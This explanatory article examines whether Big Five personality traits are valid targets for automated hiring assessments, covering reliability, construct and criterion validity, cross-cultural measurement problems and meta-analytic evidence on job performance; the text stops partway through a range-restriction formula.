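# Are the Big Five personality traits a valid target for automated hiring assessments?

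## What would make a personality trait a valid target for a hiring system?

The Big Five are broad dimensions on which people's typical behaviour differs: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists found them by looking for patterns in the words people use to describe themselves and one another. Employers and recruitment software companies score job applicants on these traits and use the scores to help decide who gets an interview or a job. Some of this software uses questionnaires, while other products use recorded interviews, chats, CVs and photographs.

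People high in openness are curious and imaginative and enjoy new ideas. Conscientious people are organised, diligent and dependable. Extraverts are sociable, energetic and assertive. Agreeable people cooperate readily and tend to trust others. People high in neuroticism worry and get upset easily, and test reports often use the name of the opposite trait, emotional stability. All five traits vary by degree, and most people are near the middle of each. Each trait also contains narrower ones that psychologists call facets, such as orderliness within conscientiousness.

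Whether a personality trait is a valid target for a hiring system depends on more than one kind of evidence. The terms used to discuss this validity come from psychological testing and machine learning.

### From application to decision

An applicant for a call centre job sends in her CV, and the employer's recruitment system replies with a link to an assessment. In the older, simpler kind of assessment, the link opens a questionnaire. The Canadian Psychological Association's *Pre-employment Personality Assessment in Personnel Selection* (2025), a fact sheet for employers, describes the usual procedure. The applicant reads a list of statements, typically 50 to 350, and marks how accurately each one describes what she usually does, thinks or feels. This normally takes less than an hour. The software then combines her answers into a score for each trait.

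The employer should have decided beforehand which traits matter. The fact sheet recommends asking people who know the job well, such as supervisors or experienced high performers, to rate how relevant each trait is to doing it. Those ratings can then serve as weights. In the fact sheet's example, which uses traits narrower than the Big Five, the formula is:

Overall score = 1.5 × risk taking + 0.5 × achievement − 2.0 × aggressiveness

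An applicant with trait scores of 3, 4 and 2 gets 4.5 + 2 − 4 = 2.5. Another who scores 4 on every trait gets 6 + 2 − 8 = 0 and ranks below the first. As the Canadian Psychological Association points out, the total does not measure any trait. It only ranks applicants. The employer invites people from the top of the list, or everyone above a cut-off, and rejects the rest, possibly before anyone at the company has read their applications.

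In the newer version, the link opens an automated video interview, in which the applicant records answers to on-screen questions without a live interviewer. Software transcribes her words, measures vocal features such as pitch and loudness, and tracks her facial expressions and head movements. A statistical model converts this data into trait scores, which can then go into the same kind of formula. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022) built such models from mock interviews. According to a summary by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the models gave higher extraversion scores to people who spoke louder and faster and smiled more. They gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who used longer words and said "OK" and "yes" less often.

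The software plays a very different role in each version. With a questionnaire, it presents the statements and adds up the answers by a fixed key, as a person could by hand. Any doubt about the score is then a doubt about the questionnaire or the honesty of the answers. With a recorded interview, the applicant never states whether she is orderly, and a model infers it from the way she talks. That estimate needs its own evidence, even if the evidence for personality questionnaires is good.

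An employer can't reliably tell from a tool's appearance whether it scores a questionnaire or infers a trait. A chatbot that presents questionnaire statements one at a time and totals the applicant's ratings is scoring a questionnaire. A language model that produces an agreeableness score from her free-text answers is inferring a trait, even if the screen looks the same to her.

### How common the tests are

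In the Fortune article *Gen Alpha may never have to write a résumé*, Burleigh (2025) reports the widely repeated figures that about 80% of the Fortune 500 use personality tests and that over 75% of employers use personality and skills tests in hiring. The first figure covers only the largest American companies, and the second includes skills tests as well as personality tests.

Surveys by professional bodies suggest that most employers don't use personality tests. CIPD, the British association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,016 organisations for its *Resourcing and talent planning report 2024*. About 61% used some kind of test or assessment to select applicants, but a little under a fifth used personality or psychological questionnaires. SHRM, its US counterpart, surveyed 2,366 human resources professionals for its *2024 Talent Trends Report*. *Pre-Hire Assessments Help Employers Find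 Great People*, Richards's summary of that survey on the website of a company that sells assessments, reports that 54% of employers use pre-employment assessments of any kind and 14% use personality tests.

None of these figures counts the employers that infer personality from behaviour, and figures on the use of technology in general are only a rough guide. CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* reports that adoption of many recruitment technologies is still fairly limited and that the use of online tests is growing slowly. In the United States, SHRM's *2025 Talent Trends* found that 43% of organisations used AI for human resources tasks in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier, but those tasks go well beyond assessing applicants. Cost is unlikely to hold back automated trait scoring. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* notes that large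 language models have made it much cheaper and technically easier to build a system that scores personality from recorded interviews.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the evidence on personality tests consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together. Height and weight have a positive correlation because taller people are generally heavier. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other with a straight-line rule, and a correlation of 1 means that knowing one determines the other exactly.

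Suppose that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and consider 100 people who scored in the top half on the test. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0, about 50 of them will be in the top half for performance. With a correlation of 0.2, about 56 will be, with 0.5 about 67, and with 0.8 about 80. A test with a small correlation can therefore be useful to a company that hires thousands of people, even though it is a poor guide to how any one of them will perform.

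*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as the extent to which scores agree across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. If our call-centre applicant gets a high extraversion score on Monday and a low one two weeks later, at least one of the scores is wrong, since her personality will hardly have changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a severe failure, in which an experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test results. The campaign group Privacy International found the same problem in hiring software when it tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). Identical CVs received different scores from the same algorithm on different attempts.

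Unreliable scores also predict badly. In classical test theory, the standard mathematical account of test error, if random error is the only problem, a score's correlation with an outcome equals the correlation a perfectly reliable score would have, multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. For example, if a trait correlates 0.30 with performance and its measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only about 0.21 (0.30 × √0.5).

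A score can be reliable but lack construct validity, the evidence that it reflects the trait it is named after. For example, software that rated extraversion purely by the quality of the applicant's microphone would give very consistent results without measuring extraversion. Extraversion, like intelligence and social class, is a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and researchers must infer it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence.

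One kind of evidence is convergent validity, which means that the score correlates with other well-established measures of the same trait. Suppose 200 employees complete an established extraversion questionnaire and also record a video interview. A correlation of 0.6 between the questionnaire scores and the software's scores would be encouraging, while a correlation of 0.1 would suggest that the software is measuring something else. This comparison is useful only if the established measure is itself valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security, so two video products that agree with each other may share the same error.

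The other sort is discriminant. Measures of two different things should not correlate more strongly than the things themselves do. Suppose extraversion and conscientiousness are nearly unrelated in the 200 employees' questionnaire results, but the software's scores for the two traits correlate at 0.7. The software is probably producing a single general impression, perhaps of how polished a speaker each person is, and reporting it as two traits.

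Criterion validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that the employer cares about, usually supervisors' ratings of job performance. To estimate it, a company could test all its applicants, hire without looking at the results, and a year later compare the scores with the ratings of those it hired. The ratings are imperfect, since supervisors have favourites and see only part of the work.

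### Targets and labels

Software that infers traits from behaviour usually gets its rules from examples. A developer might gather a thousand recorded interviews and label each one with a number, such as the interviewer's rating of the person's extraversion. The quantity that the labels record is the model's target. Training adjusts the model to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels. The developer then checks how well the outputs match the labels on interviews that were not used in training.

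A good match at this stage shows that the model can reproduce interviewers' ratings, but not whether those ratings are right. Suppose the interviewers tended to mark down people with foreign accents on conscientiousness. A model that learned to do the same would match their ratings better than one that ignored accents, so its measured accuracy would be higher.

The choice of label can also change what a trait name refers to. Hickman and colleagues trained some of their models to predict people's own questionnaire scores and others to predict interviewers' ratings. An "extraversion" score from the first kind of model estimates how a person would describe herself, while one from the second estimates how an interviewer would see her. The models trained on interviewers' ratings generally agreed better with their labels, but that doesn't show which label is closer to how the person behaves day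 to day at work.

The best-known case of a bad label, discussed by Jacobs and Wallach, comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients who would benefit most. Developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and they used the cost of care as a proxy for need because costs are recorded and need is not. Their models therefore predicted future costs from past ones. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra support were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the mistake was treating cost as need.

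*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct target variables, finds that many prediction tasks are really measurement problems of this kind. It supports Mussgnug's earlier argument that recasting measurement as prediction changes the developer's goal from measuring a concept to predicting one existing measurement of it. The temptation to do this is strong with personality, because questionnaire scores and interviewers' ratings are already labeled with the trait's name.

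### Four separate questions

"Are the Big Five a valid target?" therefore breaks up into four questions:

1. Is the trait a sound construct? In other words, does a word like "conscientiousness" pick out a real and fairly stable difference between people?
2. Does the trait predict performance in the job that the employer is filling?
3. Does this particular software's score measure the trait?
4. Is it fair and lawful to use the score to decide who gets the job?

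The questions are related, since the third would make no sense if conscientiousness did not exist, but a yes to one never implies a yes to the next. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, define validity in terms of a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose, and so reject the phrase "a valid test" as incomplete. Theorists disagree about how much validity should cover. Jacobs and Wallach include the social consequences of using a score in its construct validity, while others would separate what a score means from whether acting on it is justified. Separating the third question from the fourth is useful here because psychologists can largely settle the third with data, while the fourth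 also requires law and ethics.

Suppose the call-centre employer buys a video product that scores conscientiousness. The trait is sound, it correlates 0.25 with performance in call-centre work, and the employer's lawyers find nothing wrong with using it. However, the software's score correlates only 0.4 with the trait. If the score is related to performance only through the trait, its correlation with performance is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Of 100 applicants in the top half on the trait, about 58 would be in the top half for performance. Of 100 in the top half on the software's score, about 53 would be, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. The product therefore fails on the third question, even though the supplier can cite decades of correct research on conscientiousness.

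The supplier might reply that its scores do correlate 0.25 with performance. In that case the software must be picking up something besides conscientiousness, perhaps fluent speech, which could well help in a call centre. The employer may be content with that, but the research on conscientiousness would then not support the product. The employer would also need to ask whether it wants to select for fluency, and how this affects applicants working in their second language.

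An extraversion questionnaire for people applying to enter data alone at night could fail on the second question. It may measure the trait accurately and put no group at a disadvantage, but still have no bearing on who will do the work well.

A system can do everything else right and still fail on the fourth question. Emotional stability may well matter for someone who answers emergency calls, and a good questionnaire can measure it. But if the questions about low mood and anxiety also screen out people with a history of depression, many of whom could do the job, the employer has an ethical problem and may also have a legal one under disability law. A higher correlation with job performance would not by itself solve either problem.

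## What are the Big Five, and how firm is the evidence for them?

Research on whether the five traits are sound constructs began with the words in a dictionary. The lexical hypothesis holds that a language acquires words for the differences between people that matter most in daily life, because people need to tell one another who is dependable and who loses their temper easily. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) describe it as one starting place for a classification of traits that all researchers could share. The approach is attractive because it draws on the vocabulary of ordinary speakers rather than one psychologist's theory, but it can only find differences that people notice and talk about.

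In 1936 the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged Webster's dictionary and found 17,953 words that describe people. Johnson (2023) explains in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* that they then set aside words for temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and words only remotely related to personality ("lean"). That left about 4,500 words for stable tendencies, such as "aggressive" and "sociable".

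### How factor analysis works

Nobody can score applicants on 4,500 traits, but many of the trait words overlap. For example, talkative people are usually outgoing too. Factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, uses such overlaps to replace many ratings with a few dimensions.

Suppose several hundred people rate themselves on four adjectives and the ratings correlate as follows. The figures are invented.

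| | Talkative | Outgoing | Organised | Hardworking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outgoing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Organised | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hardworking | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The simplest method, principal components analysis, first puts the four ratings on the same scale, so that each contributes one unit of variation and the total is 4. It then finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much of this variation as possible. Here that sum weights all four equally and captures 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8 units, or 45% of the total. The next best dimension, among those uncorrelated with the first, is the sum of the ratings on the two sociable words minus the sum on the two diligent ones. It captures 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4 units, or 35%. The remaining two dimensions capture only 0.4 units each, so the researcher drops them and keeps the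 first two, which together capture 80% of the variation.

"Everything added together" and "sociable minus diligent" are hard to interpret, so researchers usually rotate the solution. They keep the same two-dimensional space but turn the axes until each adjective lies as close as possible to one of them. After rotation, "talkative" and "outgoing" correlate 0.89 with one axis and 0.06 with the other, and these correlations are reversed for "organised" and "hardworking". The correlations are called the adjectives' loadings. The researcher names the two factors extraversion and conscientiousness based on which adjectives load on each.

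The logic is the same with hundreds of adjectives, though the arithmetic is longer. The researcher still has to decide which words to include and how many factors to keep, and much of the argument about the Big Five is about these two decisions. If nobody had asked about being organised or hardworking, the analysis could not have found conscientiousness. There are several rules for choosing how many factors to keep, and they don't always give the same number.

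### How five became the standard number

Raymond Cattell reduced Allport and Odbert's list to a few dozen variables in the 1940s. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal of the US Air Force reported that the same five factors recurred in ratings on Cattell's variables from several different groups of people. Lewis Goldberg later recovered the five factors from new sets of adjectives and named them the "Big Five". In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), his history of the model, Goldberg credits much of its popularity to critics who tried to replace it and failed.

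Paul Costa and Robert McCrae came to the model through personality questionnaires. Factor analyses of existing questionnaires first yielded three dimensions, and Costa and McCrae later added two more, according to *Self-Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*. Their revised inventory, the NEO PI-R, has 240 items and measures 30 facets, six for each trait. Many researchers use free equivalents, such as the 120-item version that *A Comprehensive Multivariate Generalizability Theory-Based Analysis of Responses to the IPIP-NEO-120* (2026) examines in data from 447,500 people. Studies of adjectives and studies of questionnaires found much the same traits, which supports the model. The two lines of work were not fully independent, though, because Costa and McCrae added agreeableness and conscientiousness after the lexical researchers had found them.

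The BFI-2 is a typical modern questionnaire. Soto and John developed it from an older 44-item inventory and presented it in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017). For the older inventory, expert judges picked adjectives that clearly belonged to one trait, and the developers turned these into short phrases such as "is outgoing, sociable" and "is a reliable worker". The BFI-2 has 60 items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each trait has three facets, which for conscientiousness are organisation, productiveness and responsibility.

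Half the items for each trait describe its low end, and the scoring reverses them to correct for people who tend to agree with whatever they read. Someone who answers 4 to all twelve conscientiousness items gets 4 on the six ordinary ones and 6 − 4 = 2 on the six reversed ones, for an average of 3, the middle of the scale. Without the reversed items, she would have averaged 4 and looked conscientious. The questionnaire also has 30-item and 15-item forms, but Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, its official page, recommends the full version for most studies because it is more reliable and valid.

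### Reliability, stability and agreement

One sign of a sound scale is that its items correlate with one another. Psychologists usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of items and the correlations among them. By a common rule of thumb, 0.7 is acceptable. Husain, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the internal consistency of the Big Five Inventory*, pooled results from 43,715 people who answered in about twenty languages. Average reliability for the BFI-2 ranged from 0.80 for agreeableness to 0.89 for neuroticism. The range for the older BFI was slightly lower, from 0.73 to 0.80.

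A harder test is whether people get the same score on another occasion. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* averaged 848 retest correlations from many questionnaires and found values between 0.69 (agreeableness) and 0.76 (extraversion), with conscientiousness at 0.72. These figures are good for research on groups, but they leave a wide margin of error for a single applicant. Suppose an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness, higher than about 84% of people. If measurement error alone keeps the correlation below 1, the standard error of her score is √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53 standard deviations. The 95% margin is about twice that, so her usual level could be anywhere from about average to the top 2 or 3%.

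People's traits change over the years, and what matters is whether they keep their rank relative to others. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies. Over an interval of 6.7 years, the correlation between first and second scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. So of 100 college students in the top half on a trait, about 68 would still be there nearly seven years later. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of newer studies with 178,503 participants, found that rank stability increases little after age 25 and that facets are less stable than the broad traits. It also found that emotional stability rises throughout life, so a nervous 22-year-old will probably be somewhat calmer at 40, even if her rank among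 people her age stays the same.

Ratings by other people suggest that the traits exist beyond how people like to describe themselves. *Personality Genomics*, a review of the genetics of personality, notes that ratings by friends and family tend to give similar results to self-reports. McCrae and a large international team had students in 50 societies rate someone they knew well, and the five factors appeared in most of the samples. A friend has much more to go on than an interviewer who has known an applicant for half an hour.

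Translated questionnaires have also widely reproduced the five factors. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of assessment methods, reports that the structure of the older Big Five Inventory generally held in a 56-nation study, although some items, mostly about openness, worked less well in South and Southeast Asia and in Africa. Most of this evidence comes from students and other educated people. It also shows only that people elsewhere can answer questions written around five factors, which is easier than finding the same five in each language's own vocabulary. In Italy, for example, translated questionnaires have yielded a neuroticism factor, while studies that started from Italian trait words have not.

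### Is five the right number?

The best-known rival model, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee's HEXACO, has six factors: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The new factor, honesty-humility, separates sincere, modest people from those who flatter and exploit others. HEXACO also redraws some boundaries. For example, it counts a quick temper as low agreeableness rather than as part of neuroticism. *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory*, a study of a questionnaire built from a southern African language, notes that the Big Five rest on word studies in English, German and Dutch, three closely related languages. The six-factor structure was more consistent than the Big Five across a larger group of languages.

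Defenders of the Big Five reply that their model does cover honesty. The NEO PI-R includes straightforwardness and modesty as facets of agreeableness. But an employer who sees only the five totals can't recover the facet scores. An applicant who is gentle but dishonest may get the same agreeableness score as one who is blunt but honest. Determining whether a separate honesty score would predict job performance better requires evidence on performance, not on how traits are structured.

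*Revisiting the IPIP-NEO Personality Hierarchy with Taxonomic Graph Analysis* (Samo, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) analysed 149,337 people's answers to a 300-item questionnaire. The analysis started from the links between single items and built upwards, whereas the usual approach starts from five traits and works down. It found 28 facets, six traits and three still broader dimensions. The six traits were neuroticism, conscientiousness and openness, plus sociability, integrity and impulsivity in place of extraversion and agreeableness. This is surprising because the items were written to measure the standard five, but the result comes from a single questionnaire and needs repeating with others. Alexander Christensen, one of the researchers, still considers the Big Five robust and predictive but thinks newer methods can improve on them, according to *New data science methods could improve understanding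 of personality and psychopathology* (Somers, 2025).

Other researchers argue for fewer factors. *Machine-Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* is a recent paper that argues for two, and *Personality traits across countries* cites studies in which only three factors replicated. Part of the disagreement is about level of detail. Facets combine into traits, and traits into broader dimensions, so the same data can give usable results with two factors or thirty.

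The five traits also overlap, which matters more in practice than how many there are. *Personality at Work* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Dilchert, 2005) reports that conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability correlate with one another in the 0.20s after correction for unreliable measurement. Even agreeing with a single item, such as "I quickly get loud in a fight", reflects both a person's agreeableness and broader tendencies towards disinhibition and getting along with others. *A facet atlas*, which mapped 268 facet scales from 13 questionnaires, found that most of them mix content from several of the Big Five. An employer who adds up an applicant's trait scores may therefore count some behaviour twice. Two suppliers that divide personality up differently can also give the same applicant different profiles without either making an error.

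### Where the five factors do not appear

The Tsimane are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, and only about a quarter of the adults can read. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, in *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), translated the Big Five Inventory into the Tsimane language and had a Tsimane researcher read it aloud to 632 adults. Translation was difficult. The language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", so the team wrote descriptions, and it dropped an item about imagination.

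The five factors did not emerge among the Tsimane. Internal consistency (alpha) ranged from 0.69 for conscientiousness to 0.31 for neuroticism, and when 34 people answered again about a year later, their new scores correlated only 0.43 on average with their first ones. Before rotation, the first factor explained 20.8% of the variation and the second only 5.2%. Most extraversion items loaded on one large factor, together with items from every other trait. Gurven and colleagues concluded that Tsimane personality has two main dimensions, prosocial behaviour and industriousness.

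The Tsimane may have been unused to questionnaires, but the team's checks make this a weaker explanation for the poor fit. The fit was no better when the team corrected for the tendency to agree, or when it looked separately at people who had been to school or spoke Spanish. The team also asked 430 adults to rate their spouses, and those ratings were less consistent than the self-reports. These checks can't rule out unfamiliarity, since even the "schooled" group had little schooling by the standards of most countries.

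Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, showed that the problem extends well beyond one small society. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They collected 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. For the surveys that shared 15 items, they compared the loadings with those from a US sample. They used a coefficient on which 1 means an identical pattern and about 0.85 is fair, and the average was 0.73. Every item grouped with the trait it was supposed to measure in only two of 23 datasets. In Ghana, for instance, one of the three conscientiousness items grouped with openness and another with agreeableness.

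The same 15 items worked much better online. Among 198,356 people from 14 of the countries who had taken the test on a website, the average was 0.90, and Ghana's figure rose from 0.68 to 0.97. This suggests that culture is not the main obstacle. But the online group was unusual, because about 81% had been to college, compared with 25% in the main set of surveys, and they had sought out a personality test.

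Education alone does not explain the gap either, because Laajaj and colleagues found no improvement when they kept only the survey respondents with some college education. Interviewers seem to contribute to the gap. The identity of the interviewer explained 9% of the variation in trait scores in a Kenyan survey that assigned interviewers at random, and 3% in a Colombian one. Some respondents' tendency to agree with every statement also contributes. Correcting for this tendency reduced the number of cases in which an item correlated negatively with others meant to measure the same trait from 17 to one.

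Most job applicants fall somewhere between these groups. A graduate in Accra who fills in a form on her laptop resembles the online sample, and her score probably means the same thing it would in Chicago. But if a warehouse applicant left school at twelve and a recruiter reads her the same questions aloud, her "conscientiousness" score may largely reflect how readily she agrees and who is asking. A supplier's American validation study can't rule this out, so the employer would need evidence from people like her, tested in the same way.

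### Description or cause

Even where the five factors appear reliably, researchers disagree about what they are. The statement "she meets deadlines because she is conscientious" treats the trait as something inside her that produces behaviour. Factor analysis can't establish that, because its correlations describe how people differ from one another, and a pattern across people need not exist within any one of them. For example, faster typists may make fewer errors than slower ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more errors when she speeds up.

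Denny Borsboom, a Dutch methodologist, has made this argument, and the American psychologist Jack Block objected earlier that factor-analysing everyday words was no way to discover how personality works. Costantini (2015) presents a network model as an alternative, in which behaviours and feelings affect one another directly, with no hidden trait behind people's answers. For example, planning ahead might help someone finish early, which in turn makes them worry less. In this model, such links produce the correlations that seem to come from a common cause.

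*If Gordon Allport was right, the Likert-type personality scales must be very poor descriptors of personality* argues that such questionnaires describe an abstract average person. It reanalyses an earlier study that scored people on how hierarchical the pattern of their answers was. The five-factor structure appeared among high scorers but not among low scorers. This finding fits the paper's argument, but it also fits the explanation given by supporters of the Big Five, that the low scorers may have lacked the cognitive and verbal skills to observe and describe their own traits accurately.

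McCrae and his colleagues defend the causal view. In their Five-Factor Theory, the traits are basic tendencies with a biological basis, and habits, skills and attitudes develop from them as a person adapts to their surroundings. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, call the five factors near universals and reject the claim that they apply to groups but not to individuals. The stability of the traits over decades fits this theory, but it would also fit a network whose links are hard to change.

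An employer can use the scores without settling this. A thermometer reading predicts illness whether or not anyone knows the cause of the fever, and a trait score can predict behaviour in the same way. But the employer can't treat the score as an explanation. A score in the 30th percentile for conscientiousness means that an applicant described herself as less orderly and diligent than most people do. It doesn't show that she has a deficiency that will make her miss deadlines in this job, where a good manager or an interesting task might change her behaviour a great deal.

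### When the same score means different things

Comparing applicants from different groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test for it in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same traits in every group. Metric invariance means that each item is also equally strongly related to its trait in every group. Scalar invariance adds that people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, regardless of group. Average scores can be validly compared between groups only if scalar invariance holds.

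Big Five questionnaires often pass the less strict tests of measurement invariance but fail the test of scalar invariance. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a short questionnaire that was tested in large samples from 19 countries and showed good configural and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance. The questionnaire's reliability in each country was also strongly related to the country's educational achievement. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* cites a comparison of 31 countries in which neuroticism failed even the test of metric invariance, though the other four traits passed.

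If applicants in one country think it boastful to choose "strongly agree" and applicants in another don't, two equally organised people might average 3.7 and 4.2 on the conscientiousness items. An employer with a cut-off of 4 would then reject the first and interview the second, although they differ only in how modestly they answer. Adding more items won't help, because the bias affects all of them in the same direction. Balancing favourable items with unfavourable, reverse-scored ones won't reliably help either. It cancels a habit of agreeing with everything, but modesty lowers the answers to favourable items and raises the answers to unfavourable ones, and both changes lower the score.

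Developers can look for and replace items that work differently across groups, and they can check each translation before anyone uses it. The risk is lower for an employer that recruits in one country and one language, but the same problem can arise between native speakers and immigrants, or between applicants with very different schooling. Until someone has tested for it, a half-point gap between two such applicants may not reflect a difference in personality.

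## How well do the Big Five predict job performance?

For about 25 years, most psychologists who studied hiring thought that personality tests hardly predicted job performance. In 1965 Robert Guion and Richard Gottier reviewed twelve years of research from the field's two main journals and wrote that it was difficult to recommend the tests for most hiring decisions "with a clear conscience". According to *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), this view lasted until 1991, when two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reached the opposite conclusion.

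The better known of the two, *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Barrick and Mount, 1991), combined 117 studies of almost 24,000 professionals, police officers, managers, salespeople, and skilled and semi-skilled workers. The studies used many different questionnaires, most of them older than the five-factor model, so raters sorted each scale into one of the Big Five. Barrick and Mount then averaged each trait's correlations with job performance, training performance, and personnel records such as salary and turnover. Conscientiousness predicted all three outcomes in all five occupational groups, with an average correlation of about 0.22 after statistical corrections. Extraversion predicted performance among managers and salespeople, and both extraversion and openness predicted success in training. Most of the other correlations were below 0.10.

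Sorting the scales by trait helped, because an average over dozens of unrelated scales can hide one trait that predicts performance. But the raw correlations had hardly changed since 1965, and much of the new optimism came from the statistical corrections. Neal Schmitt, one of five former journal editors whose views Morgeson and colleagues collected, points out that the average correlation was 0.09 in Guion and Gottier's review and that the best of the Big Five reached only 0.13 in Barrick and Mount's.

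Researchers commonly made three corrections. The first allows for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, which isn't a flaw in the test. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Using the higher figure, the correction raises a correlation of 0.13 to 0.17 (0.13 divided by the square root of 0.6). The second allows for random error in the test. This makes sense for a theorist who wants to know how the trait relates to performance, but an employer has to use the scores it gets, errors included. The third, which has caused the most trouble, allows for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when researchers can study only the people an employer hired.

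### Present estimates

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the meta-analyses for most of the common selection methods. They corrected for unreliable ratings but not for error in the test, and they corrected for range restriction only where they had sound evidence of its size. For the Big Five, they combined three meta-analyses whose studies mostly did not overlap. The raw correlations for conscientiousness in these meta-analyses ranged from 0.11 to 0.21.

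The same team published slightly updated figures in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The table gives the average correlation with overall job performance and the range that should contain the correlations for the middle 80% of settings. Where the source gives only the bottom of that range, the top shown here is as far above the average as the bottom is below it.

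| Selection method | Average correlation | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

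Conscientiousness predicts job performance about as well as an ordinary unstructured interview, which many employers trust far more than any questionnaire. Both predict it about half as well as a structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide.

The ranges matter as much as the averages. A conscientiousness test that correlates 0.40 with performance in one company may be nearly useless in another, and an employer can't tell from the average which kind it is. For each of the other four traits, the range includes zero, so in at least a tenth of settings, preferring extraverted or agreeable applicants would not improve performance or would slightly lower it. Sackett and colleagues suggest that the correlations vary because questionnaires with the same label differ, studies differ in design, and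 "overall performance" can mean output alone in one study and output plus helpfulness in another. Some of the variation must also reflect real differences between jobs.

Questionnaires seem to predict job performance better when they ask what people are like at work rather than in general. This is an inexpensive change, made by adding "at work" to each statement or through the instructions. The average for conscientiousness rises to 0.25, with almost no variation between settings beyond what chance and measurement error would produce. Emotional stability rises from 0.09 to 0.23 and extraversion from 0.11 to 0.21. Fewer studies support these figures, but the logic is reasonable, since someone can be tidy at the office and chaotic at home.

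*Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2021) is a broader synthesis with similar results, combining 54 meta-analyses that covered 554,778 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for extraversion and −0.15 for neuroticism. Academic performance was more strongly correlated with conscientiousness (0.28), but hardly at all with extraversion (−0.01) or neuroticism (−0.03). Employers therefore can't assume that the traits of a good student are those of a good employee. The agreement with Sackett and colleagues is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because meta-analyses on the same question often reuse the same studies.

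All these correlations describe a trait used alone, but an employer that already uses other methods needs to know what the trait adds to them. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for a combination of six predictors: a cognitive test, a structured interview, a biographical questionnaire, an integrity test, a situational judgement test and a conscientiousness test. With the revised figures, conscientiousness received a weight of −0.04, close to zero, because the other methods, presumably the integrity test above all, already capture what it could contribute. An employer with a good interview and an integrity test therefore has little reason to buy a conscientiousness score as well, even though the trait may still be relevant to performance.

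### Why the older corrections were too large

Suppose a company tests 1,000 applicants and hires the 500 with the highest scores. A year later, it can compare scores with job performance only for those 500. Their scores vary less than those of all 1,000 applicants, so the correlation comes out too low.

Researchers correct for this with a ratio, U, which is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If the applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top half have a standard deviation of about 0.60, so U is 1/0.60, or 1.67. The usual formula is:

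Corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

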